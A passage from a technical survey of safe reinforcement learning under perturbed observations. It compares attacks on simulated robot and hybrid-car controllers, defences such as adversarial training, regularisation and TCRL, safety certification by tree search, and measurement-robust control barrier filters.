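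These policies were trained without noise, and the simulated robots passed each reading to the policy unfiltered. Designers of real robots usually train with noise and filter the readings. Averaging four independent readings, for example, halves the typical error. The costs under random noise are therefore probably higher than a carefully built robot would incur from noise of the same size. Filtering does much less against errors that persist in one direction.

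### From body sensors to camera images

The simulated robots in Run and Circle receive exact readings of their own bodies' state, apart from the perturbation. The attacker may change every reading at every step, and nothing checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. A real robot could raise an alarm if its position readings moved one way while its speed sensor reported motion the other way. An attacker might learn to keep the readings consistent, but it would then have fewer perturbations to choose from, and these experiments do not show how much harm those could do.

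There is little evidence from camera input. The closest experiment is the one on the physical robot, where the attacker changed the 128 numbers after the image had been compressed, as someone who had broken into the robot's software could. Changing the scene in front of the camera is harder, because a given change to the 128 numbers may not correspond to any image the camera could produce. The Notre Dame team left attacks on visual inputs to future work. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, so by the calculation above, an attacker who could alter them freely would have a much larger advantage over random noise than in any of these experiments, unless the compression removed most of the changes.

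## Training policies to keep the constraint under perturbed observations

The undefended policies in these experiments learned from correct observations. A designer who expects errors can include them in training, so that the policy learns to keep a safety margin large enough to meet the constraint despite them. This margin reduces reward, and the delivery robot example shows by how much.

### What robustness costs the delivery robot

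Suppose the designer knows that the robot misreads 5% of crowded corridors as clear. If the robot drives fast whenever its reading is "clear", it can drive fast in at most $(0.2-0.05)/0.95 = 15.8\%$ of the crowds it recognises. At that rate, its cost with misreadings is exactly 0.1. With correct readings it earns 0.58 per step, compared with 0.60 for the policy that ignores errors.

An adversary may hide a larger share of the crowds. For each maximum hidden share, the table lists the policy with the highest reward when the readings are correct, among policies that stay within budget for any hidden share up to that maximum.

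| Largest share of crowds hidden | Fast when reading is "clear" | Fast when reading is "crowded" | Reward with correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 100% | 15.8% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 67% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 50% or more | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |

Up to a share of 20%, the robot gives up only fast runs through crowds. Above 20%, it must also slow down when the corridor looks clear, which is when it earns most of its reward. If an adversary can swap the two readings at will, the readings are useless and the reward falls to 0.20. Most of the reward lost to robustness therefore depends on how strong an adversary the designer assumes.

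### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training attacks the policy while it learns. Liu and colleagues built it into PPO-Lagrangian, where each iteration has six steps:

1. The policy acts while an adversary perturbs every observation. The program records the perturbed observations, the actions, and the true rewards and costs.
2. PPO updates the policy on the perturbed observations, so the agent learns which actions work well given what it actually received.
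3. The multiplier reacts to the cost measured under attack.
4. The two extra critics that the attacks use, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, learn from stored experience.
5. The adversary computes its next perturbations from the updated critics and policy.
6. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ grows by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value.

Step 3 keeps raising the multiplier until the policy meets the budget under attack. Such a policy usually stays below the budget when its observations are correct.

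The delivery robot example shows why the adversary must keep changing. If the adversary hides every crowd, the robot only receives the reading "clear" and gets no data on how to act on "crowded". If it happens to drive fast on "crowded", training against a fixed adversary would never reveal the mistake, and the robot would exceed its budget as soon as the attack stopped. An updated maximum-cost adversary stops hiding crowds once the robot drives fast more often on "crowded" than on "clear", so the robot learns to slow down on both readings.

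The radius starts small because a strong attack on an untrained agent can keep it from exploring, which makes it too cautious early on.

Each perturbation takes up to 200 gradient steps to compute. Liu and colleagues report training times from four hours for Car-Run to seven days for Ant-Circle, with four processors per agent. They also warn that the method is expensive outside simulation, because a physical robot would have to operate under attack while collecting training data.

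### What the defended policies gave up

The table compares undefended PPO-Lagrangian with policies trained against the maximum-cost (MC) or maximum-reward (MR) attack. Rewards are measured with correct observations. Each pair of costs shows the cost under the MC attack, then under the MR attack, at the radius used in training. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | Reward, undefended | Reward, MC-trained | Costs, MC-trained | Reward, MR-trained | Costs, MR-trained |
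|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 498 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 3.0 / 13.5 | 226 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 2.2 / 5.3 | 596 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 1.4 / 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 0.9 / 11.2 | 358 | 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 1.9 / 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

Without the defence, the same attacks caused costs of 20 to 184. Training against the MC attack reduced the reward by 10% in Car-Run, 40% in Car-Circle and 56% in Drone-Circle.

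In Car-Run, the MC-trained car loses reward because it drives slowly enough to stay within the speed limit even under attack. It earns 506 with correct observations and 553 under the MC attack, still at zero cost. Its margin is larger than a wrong speed reading alone would require. If the radius of 0.05 is in the same units as the limit of 1.5, driving 3.3% slower would offset that error and lose about 18 units of reward, whereas the policy gave up 55. But the adversary also changes all the car's other readings.

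The MC-trained policies met the limit under the MC attack in all six tasks but exceeded it under the MR attack in five. In Drone-Run, the MR attack still caused a cost of 13.5, so the MC attack was again not the worst case. A policy can therefore learn to withstand the MC attack's perturbations without becoming safe against others. Policies trained against the MR attack did better, exceeding the limit in three of the twelve combinations of task and attack.

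Even then, another kind of attack can succeed. In Drone-Circle, the MC-trained policies incurred a cost of 7.6 under the action-difference attack, and the MR-trained ones incurred 12.3.

The reward lost to the defence also depends on the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues applied the same defence to FOCOPS in Car-Circle, the MR-trained policies earned a reward of 306, about the same as the undefended ones, and their cost stayed below 2 under both attacks. Undefended FOCOPS was already more cautious than PPO-Lagrangian in that task, so it may have had less reward to lose.

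Training with random noise is a much simpler defence, and it works well against random noise. It reduced the cost under noise from 16.7 to 1.0 in Car-Run and from 29.6 to 2.1 in Car-Circle, while reducing the reward by less than 4%. In Drone-Circle, the cost under noise was still 7.3, above the limit. Noise training gave almost no protection against errors chosen by an attacker in the car tasks. The MC attack still caused a cost of 184 in Car-Run, and 71 in Car-Circle, where the undefended policies had 39.

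### Penalising changes in the action

State-adversarial regularisation collects its data with correct observations and changes the training loss instead. For each recorded state $s$, the program searches the allowed set for an observation $\tilde{s}$ that changes the policy's action distribution as much as possible. It then adds to the PPO-Lagrangian loss the penalty

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big),$$

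where $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The update treats $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ as a fixed target, so it moves the action at the false observation towards the action at the true one. Zhang and colleagues developed this method in 2020 for problems with a reward only, and Liu and colleagues added it to PPO-Lagrangian for comparison.

With a safety cost, the method updates the multiplier from the cost under correct observations, so training never measures the cost under attack. For the delivery robot, the penalty brings the probabilities of driving fast on "clear" and "crowded" closer together, say to 0.6 and 0.2. The robot meets its limit of 0.1 throughout training, but an adversary that hides every crowd raises the cost to $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. This is below the undefended robot's 0.5 but still three times the limit.

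In the 2022 experiments, the standard version kept at least 85% of the undefended policy's reward in every task, but its cost under the MC attack ranged from 14 to 126. Its cost was higher than the undefended policy's in four of the six tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tried choosing $\tilde{s}$ with their own attacks. With the MR attack, training failed in three tasks, where rewards were below 30% of normal. They explain that this attack picks observations that lead to highly rewarded actions, and the penalty trains the agent to replace those actions with less rewarding ones. With the MC attack, training failed in one task.

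### Two studies with opposite rankings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the 2026 study led from Notre Dame, includes a test of these defences that seems to reverse the result. The team used its black-box method to attack the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The table compares the costs under this attack with the 2022 costs, which are the higher of those under the MC and MR attacks.

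| Training | Car-Circle, 2022 | Car-Circle, 2026 | Drone-Circle, 2022 | Drone-Circle, 2026 | Drone-Run, 2022 | Drone-Run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89 | 97 | 24 | 43 | 79 | 66 |
| Random noise | 95 | 72 | 23 | 47 | 33 | 259 |
| Adversarial, MC | 9 | 65 | 11 | 43 | 13 | 108 |
| Adversarial, MR | 2 | 67 | 7 | 29 | 7 | 210 |
| Regularised, action-difference | 126 | 56 | 73 | 15 | 52 | 29 |
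| Regularised, MC | 91 | 0.8 | 55 | 10 | 23 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, MR | 99 | 31 | 52 | 14 | failed | failed |

Adversarial training had the lowest costs in all three tasks in the 2022 study, whereas regularisation did in the 2026 study. The studies differ in three ways that could explain the conflicting results.

The first difference is the radius. Liu and colleagues trained and attacked the policies at 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, while the 2026 costs were measured at 0.10. The adversarially trained policies were therefore tested on errors up to two to four times as large as any in their training. Their high costs suggest that the protection does not extend far beyond the training radius, but do not contradict the good results within it.

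A larger radius only gives an adversary more choices, so the radius cannot explain the low costs of the regularised policies. In Car-Circle, MC-regularised policies had a cost of 91 at a radius of 0.05, yet the Notre Dame team's black-box attack at 0.10 caused a cost of only 0.8, and access to the policy's gradients raised that to just 7.5. The most likely explanation is that harmful observations exist but this attack does not find them. The 2022 results support this, since the action-difference attack caused a cost of 0.04 for the same kind of policy. A low cost under one attack is therefore weak evidence that these policies are safe, because a different attack has already succeeded.

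The number of policies also differs, since Liu and colleagues averaged over five random seeds and the Notre Dame team tested one policy per defence and task. The team may have happened to test an unusually robust policy in Car-Circle, although the spread of 17 around the 2022 average of 91 makes that unlikely.

The Drone-Run comparison is also a problem because the adversarially trained policies appear to do worse than the undefended one, with costs of 108 and 210 against 66. But 66 understates the undefended policy's weakness, since random noise of the same size produced a cost of about 129, and the team's own attack with access to the policy's gradients produced 267. Episodes in this test also ran for up to 300 steps, three times as long as in 2022, so the two Drone-Run columns are not on the same scale.

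In the 2026 test too, regularisation lowered the return when observations were correct, to 553 in Drone-Run compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy.

The team also tested a defence that corrupts the recordings from which the attacker learns, without changing the policy. They added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. In Drone-Circle, this reduced the cost caused by the attack in 14 of 15 conditions, but it also made the recordings much less useful to legitimate users, whose imitation policies fell from a return of 740 to at most 387. In Drone-Run, the corrupted recordings sometimes made the attack up to 25 times more damaging.

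### The same defences in a hybrid car

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) tests the same seven training methods on a simulated Toyota hybrid. The controller observes the battery's charge and the car's speed and sets the engine's power over a standard 11-kilometre test drive. Its reward is the negative of the fuel burned, and its cost measures how far the charge goes outside an allowed band. Each reading can be wrong by up to 0.015. The table gives averages over four seeds.

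| Training | Fuel, correct readings (g) | Cost, correct readings | Cost, MC attack | Cost, MR attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 334 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 345 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial, MC | 342 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial, MR | 341 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Regularised, action-difference | 324 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 43.8 |
| Regularised, MC | 316 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.3 |
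| Regularised, MR | 1,114 | 201 | 202 | 203 |

The MR attack slightly reduces the undefended car's fuel use, from 334 to 330 grams, and nearly triples its cost, as the theory of tempting policies predicts. Training against that attack reduces the cost under it by two thirds and raises fuel use by about 2%. This is a much smaller loss of performance than for most of the simulated robots, although the errors were also smaller. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 for the undefended cost of 10.3.

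The regularised controllers support the 2022 finding that this kind of training is unreliable. Two of them burn less fuel than the undefended controller but violate the battery constraint heavily even with correct readings. Training never got them to satisfy the constraint, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well regularisation protects a controller that satisfies it.

Noise training gave about the same protection here as training against the MC attack, without computing attacks. This may be because the hybrid has only two readings. The calculation comparing random with chosen errors showed that noise typically changes an action by 41% of the worst case with the hybrid's two readings and by 10% with the ant's 33. Noise training therefore exposes the hybrid's controller to errors much closer to the worst ones than it would the ant's.

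### Perturbations linked over time

In the attacks so far, the error at one step places no limit on the error at the next. Xu and colleagues instead consider attacks that build up gradually. In one of their examples, attackers aim a laser at a car's camera and slowly brighten it to imitate the morning sun. In another, an attacker hijacks a warehouse robot's positioning signal and shifts its apparent position further and further. Their growing limit on the change in the perturbation $p_t$ is

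$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert.$$

If the limit is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the last perturbation had size 0.05, the next limit is 0.015.

Their defence, TCRL, does not train against an explicit adversary. It replaces the ordinary cost critic with one that assumes the worst at every future step:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

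Here $\Omega(s')$ is the set of actions the policy might take in state $s'$ if its observation were off by up to the radius. The program finds this set by computing upper and lower bounds on the network's output, layer by layer. The bounds may include actions that no allowed observation would produce, so they make the estimate more conservative. The multiplier update then uses this worst-case cost. The printed training loss has a minimum in place of the maximum, which would estimate the best case. The critic allows any error within the radius at each step, including errors linked over time.

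TCRL also has two constraints on the reward, each with its own multiplier. One limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps, and the other limits how quickly the spread of recent rewards can change. Xu and colleagues reason that an attacker could otherwise learn the reward function from past rewards and predict how to reduce future ones. The attacks in their experiments use critics instead, so the experiments do not test this reasoning directly.

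The table gives costs for a ball-shaped robot and a car, averaged over ten seeds. The linked attack is designed to lower the reward and raise the cost at once. "Adversarial" is the MC-trained version of PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Linked attack: undefended | Linked attack: adversarial | Linked attack: TCRL | MC attack: adversarial | MC attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
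| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL has the lowest cost under the linked attack in every task, by a wide margin for the ball and a small one for the car. Under the MC attack, adversarial training does better than TCRL in all four tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its being trained on that attack.

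The MC attack harms TCRL more than the linked attack does in every task. The linked attack, which is meant to lower reward, even raises TCRL's, from 760 to 900 in Car-Run. Judged by the highest cost under any of the attacks tested, TCRL is better than adversarial training for the ball (15.6 against 25.3 in Circle and 6.6 against 29.3 in Run), and adversarial training is slightly better for the car. The experiments included neither the MR attack, which was the harder test for MC-trained policies in 2022, nor a regularised policy.

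Removing parts of TCRL shows that the worst-case critic provides the safety and the reward constraints recover some of the lost performance. Without the critic, the cost under the linked attack rose to 17.5 in Ball-Circle and 20.5 in Car-Run. Without the reward constraints, the cost in those two tasks fell to zero, but the reward fell by 17% in both.

### Adversaries that learn

Training against a greedy attack does not teach a policy to guard against harm that takes several wrong steps in a row. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained policies against their learned adversary, on problems with a reward but no constraints. They alternated between training the adversary to minimise the return of a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed adversary.

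*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what such training can teach with the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather and the wide one in fog. Making the traveller's steps less sensitive to small errors does not make the traveller choose the wide bridge, because that choice depends on what errors would do later, on the bridge.

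Alternating training roughly doubles the amount of experience needed. It also works poorly with off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored experience, because the adversary has to learn against a fixed policy, while an off-policy agent's policy changes constantly.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training the adversary separately. Its gain is exactly the agent's loss, so the adversary's value function is the agent's own value function under attack with the sign reversed. The agent's critic can therefore serve both. They also penalise the adversary for departing from random noise, which gives the best adversary a simple form:

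$$\nu(\tilde{s} \mid s) \ \propto\ p(\tilde{s} \mid s)\, e^{-V(s,\tilde{s})/\alpha}.$$

Here $p$ is uniform noise within the radius, and $V(s,\tilde{s})$ is the agent's expected return if it is in state $s$ but acts on $\tilde{s}$. The errors are nearly random when $\alpha$ is large and concentrate on the worst cases as $\alpha$ shrinks.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the best version of the new method earned a reward of 4,647 under the most harmful of eight attacks, after a million steps of experience. Ordinary alternating training with a similar agent earned 1,823 after six million. The undefended agent earned −51 under attack, but with correct observations it earned 10,985, compared with the robust agent's 6,027. On another robot, Walker2d, plain regularisation did slightly better than the new method, at 5,180 against 4,981.

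These tasks have no safety cost, but the shortcut also applies to tasks that have one. A maximum-cost adversary's value function is the policy's own cost value function under attack, which TCRL's worst-case critic estimates. Liu and colleagues left adversarial training for off-policy constrained algorithms to future work.

### Robustness as a constraint

Regularisation has the same weakness as a fixed penalty for collisions: someone has to choose $\beta$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that $\beta$ is in effect a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. They state the goal as a constraint instead:

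$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) - \min_\nu J_r(\pi\circ\nu) \ \le\ \eta\,\lvert J_r(\pi_k)\rvert,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the share of its return that the designer is willing to lose to an attack. Nobody can compute the worst-case return exactly, so training uses an upper bound on the loss, based on how much the policy's action distribution can change. The multiplier rises when this bound is above the tolerance and falls when it is below.

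Their evaluation used 2,328 learned attackers for each method on each robot, whereas earlier studies used between 30 and 216. The table compares fixed and learned weights for state-adversarial regularisation. "Worst" is the lowest return among three families of attack.

| Robot | Fixed weight: correct readings | Fixed weight: worst | Learned weight: correct readings | Learned weight: worst | Tolerated loss | Actual loss |
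|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 20% | 53% |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 | 10% | 33% |

Learning the weight made a large difference for HalfCheetah and Walker2d but none for Hopper. The actual loss was still well above the tolerance for two of the three robots, so a designer cannot yet rely on $\eta$ as a limit. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that dropping part of the bound, which they do to keep training stable, can allow violations.

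All their tasks have only a reward. A safety version would need to constrain the cost under attack, because a limit on lost reward does not protect against attacks that raise both reward and cost. Hiding every crowd from the delivery robot raises its reward, so the robot stays within any limit on lost reward even though its cost is five times the cost limit.

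## What can be proved about violations under perturbation

An attack experiment gives only a lower bound on the harm perturbed observations can do, because a stronger attack may exist. The MC-regularised policies, for example, had almost no cost under one attack and a high cost under another. A proof can give an upper bound that covers every adversary within the perturbation radius. Proofs that assume little about the environment give very weak bounds, and proofs that give stronger bounds need a model of how it behaves.

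### Bounds from the smoothness of the policy

Liu and colleagues bound the extra cost by how quickly the policy's actions change with its observation. They measure the change by the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. The bounds use four quantities:

- $L$ is the smoothness of the policy: $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s'),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le L\,\lVert s' - s\rVert$ for any two states.
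- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, so an adversary can change the probability of any set of actions by at most $L\epsilon$.
- $C_m$ is the largest possible cost of a single step.
- $p_s$ is the chance of entering an unsafe state directly from $s$ if the agent takes the most dangerous action.

Suppose first that the adversary perturbs the observation in state $s$ only, and all later observations are correct. The expected cost from $s$ then rises by at most

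$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

For the proof, note that the absolute changes in the action probabilities sum to at most $2L\epsilon$. For any action, the expected immediate cost is at most $p_s C_m$, and the discounted future cost is at most $\gamma C_m/(1-\gamma)$ because no step has a cost above $C_m$.

Write $\Delta$ for the largest value of the one-step bound in any state. If the adversary perturbs every observation, a policy that meets its budget with correct observations satisfies

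$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \ \le\ d + \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The proof treats the attacked policy $\pi\circ\nu$ as another policy for the same CMDP. It then uses an inequality from the original CPO paper that limits how far the cost returns of two policies can differ. This limit combines the largest cost increase from switching policies for one step, given by the one-step bound, with a term that accounts for the attacked agent visiting different states afterwards.

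With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$, $p_s = 0.1$ and $L\epsilon = 0.01$, the episode bound allows a cost 983 above the budget. But no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100 here, since that is the total when every step costs 1. The bound is informative only if $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.0025.

A simpler argument gives a better result. Run the attacked and the unattacked agent side by side, using the same random draws wherever possible. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most $L\epsilon$. Their costs are identical until this first happens, and differ by at most $C_m$ per step from then on. Adding up the steps gives

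$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le J_c(\pi) + \frac{L\epsilon\, C_m}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma L\epsilon)}.$$

| $L\epsilon$ | Extra cost allowed by the episode bound | Extra cost allowed by the side-by-side bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 9.1 |
| 0.0025 | 99 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 983 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 80,469 | 92 |

Liu and colleagues call their bound tight because the extra cost it allows shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ or $L$ does. A bound is usually called tight if some case reaches it, which is true of the side-by-side bound but not of theirs. An attack can reach the side-by-side bound if the first wrong action costs $C_m$ at that step and at every later one, so no proof that uses only $L\epsilon$, $C_m$ and $\gamma$ can give a smaller bound.

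Even the better bound requires a very smooth policy. The simulated robots draw their actions from a normal distribution, so for a single action component, $L\epsilon = 0.0025$ means that an attack can shift the average action by only 0.6% of its standard deviation. In Car-Run, where the radius was 0.05, $L$ would have to be 0.05 or less. If the car's readings are in the same units as the track, the probability of any action could then differ by at most 10 percentage points between the middle of the avenue and the boundary 2 units away. A car that behaves so similarly in both places would struggle to stay on the avenue.

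Liu and colleagues see the term $p_s$ as a reason for a policy to stay away from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but even setting $p_s$ to zero only lowers the bound from 983 to 982, because the proof already assumes the worst possible future after the first wrong action.

### Exact and approximate adversaries

Liu and colleagues also remark that a policy that meets its budget under the maximum-cost adversary is safe under every adversary with the same radius. If $\nu^*$ is the adversary that truly maximises the cost, this follows from the definition:

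$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le J_c(\pi\circ\nu^*) \le d \quad \text{for every } \nu.$$

The true maximiser has to plan ahead, since its best choice now depends on the perturbations it will make later. Its value function solves

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big].$$

If there are finitely many states and observations, a program can start from any guess for $V^*$ and apply the right side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, 917 passes are enough to reduce an error of 100 to 0.01. This computation is easy for the delivery robot but impossible for a robot with 33 continuous readings.

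The attack used in training replaces $V^*$ with the critic of the unattacked policy, so it misses harm that takes several wrong steps in a row, such as when the robot two steps from a ledge falls off. The proof of the remark defines the adversary with this critic, but then treats the critic as if it solved the equation above.

The gradient search may also stop at a local maximum, and the critic is a trained approximation. There is no bound on the combined error, which matters in practice, since the MC-trained policies often exceeded their limit under the maximum-reward attack.

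Xu and colleagues prove that the worst-case cost is the only solution to the equation that TCRL's critic is trained to solve, but the trained network again only approximates that solution.

The corresponding remark about the maximum-reward adversary gives a weaker guarantee, even when the adversary maximises reward exactly. If a policy meets its budget under that adversary, no perturbation within the radius can turn it into a tempting policy. A perturbation may still make it unsafe, as in the variant where the delivery robot gets stuck in crowds and hiding the crowds from it raises the cost but lowers the reward.

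### Certifying that the agent cannot reach an unsafe state

Approximate calculations can still give a guarantee if every error makes the agent look less safe than it is. Early methods of this kind for reinforcement learning focused on reward. *CROP*, for instance, certifies that a policy's action in a given state will not change under small perturbations, and gives a lower bound on the policy's total reward. A lower bound on reward does not limit the delivery robot's violations, because the robot earns more when an adversary hides the crowds from it.

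*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2024) certifies safety directly. Its certificate is the largest perturbation radius at which no adversary can bring the agent into an unsafe state within a given number of steps. It covers every possible attack on a run, so it does not rely on averages.

The method assumes a deterministic environment, a known starting state and a simulator that can compute the result of each action. The agent may act on raw inputs such as images, but the true state must be available during training. The network can then learn to predict the state from the image, and safety can be clearly defined in terms of that state.

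Their algorithm, TASC, searches a tree of action sequences. The root is the starting state. Since nothing is random, each action leads to exactly one next state, so the only uncertainty is which actions an adversary can induce. For each action on a path, let $e_t$ be the smallest perturbation that makes the policy choose it at step $t$. An adversary can force the whole path only if its radius covers the largest of these, so the certified radius is

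$$\min_{\text{unsafe paths}}\ \max_t\ e_t.$$

Suppose the robot near the ledge steps forward if its reading is off by 0.03, and takes the second, fatal step only if the reading is off by 0.08. If this is the only way to fall within two steps, the robot is safe for two steps at any radius below 0.08. Given ten steps, an adversary might first steer it to a spot where errors of 0.05 are enough to make it fall. Allowing more steps can shrink the certified radius but never enlarge it.

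With five actions, a complete tree of 15 steps has about 30 billion paths, but the search can skip any branch that requires a larger perturbation than an unsafe path it has already found. Wu and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning it never certifies a radius at which an attack succeeds, and complete, meaning it finds a certificate if there is one.

The method was tested on simulated motorway driving over 5, 10 and 15 steps. Policies from plain training and from ordinary adversarial training received no meaningful certificate. Combining adversarial training with learning to predict the true state improved certified safety and kept ordinary reward high. Because the method is complete, the missing certificates suggest a real weakness in the other policies, if the search finished.

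A certificate covers one starting state and at most 15 decisions in these tests, so a long drive would need many certificates. The method also does not apply directly to the delivery robot, because crowds appear at random in that problem. Branching on every random event as well as every action would extend the method to this case, but the tree would grow much faster.

### Filters that correct actions at run time

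Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast $h$ can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the edge.

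Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a speed $u$ that it can set directly, and $h$ is its distance from a stop line in front of the wall. The filter requires $u \le kh$, which lowers the speed limit as the robot nears the line and prevents it from crossing. With $k = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the line, and at half a metre per second when it is half a metre away.

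This fails if the measured distance is too large. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore add a margin for measurement error. They assume that the state changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the control and the functions $f$ and $g$ are known. Write $a(x) = \nabla h(x) f(x)$ for the part of the change in $h$ that happens regardless of the control, and $b(x) = \nabla h(x) g(x)$ for the effect of the control. The ordinary filter requires $a(x) + b(x)u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If the estimate $\hat{x}$ is within a distance $e$ of the true state, the robust filter requires

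$$a(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x})\,u + \alpha(h(\hat{x})) \ \ge\ e\,\big(K_a + K_\alpha + K_b \lVert u\rVert\big).$$

The constants $K_a$, $K_\alpha$ and $K_b$ limit how quickly the three terms on the left can change with the state. Moving from the estimate to the true state can therefore lower the left side by at most the right side, so the ordinary condition holds at the true state. Dean and colleagues prove that the robot then never leaves the safe set. For the robot and the wall, the condition becomes $u \le k(\hat{h} - e)$. With an error of up to 0.2 metres and an estimated distance of 0.5 metres, the speed limit falls from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second.

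The error can be too large for any control to satisfy the condition. If $e K_b$ exceeds the size of $b(\hat{x})$, a stronger control raises the required margin faster than it improves safety. Designers often let the filter violate the condition slightly at a penalty so that a solution always exists, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway whose pitch reading was always 0.2 too low. The Segway left its safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the pitch, although the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for. They estimated the constants from a grid of states, so the theorem's conditions held only approximately. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues,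 2021) later applied the method to a real Segway with a stereo camera.

The filter needs a bound on the error in the estimated state, but an attacker's limit is usually a radius around the camera image or other raw input. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) converts this radius into a bound on the state error while the system runs. It uses network verification, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's output for all inputs within the radius. The filter then picks a control that is safe for every state within those bounds.

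GUARDIAN was tested on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and finds its position from small runway images. Without the filter, changes of up to 0.021 in each pixel made the aircraft leave the runway. The filter kept it on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds per step. But the safe set is calculated on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The proof also assumes that a single direction of control is safe for all the states the aircraft might be in.

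This assumption fails near an obstacle. If a robot may be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre, steering left is correct in one case and wrong in the other. Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared several filters on this problem in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The table gives their results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables at the larger of two error levels, with 1,000 runs per filter.

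| How the filter allows for error | Collisions | Goal not reached in time | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Fixed margin, smaller setting | 15.5% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Fixed margin, larger setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Margin that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Control must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.3 |
| Worst case for all terms except the control's effect | 0% | 0% | 2.3 |
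| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |

This comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' filter. The fixed margins come from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), which proves that they keep the safe set intact only for small errors. Larger margins strengthen the guarantee, but very large ones make the control fluctuate sharply in response to tiny changes in the state.

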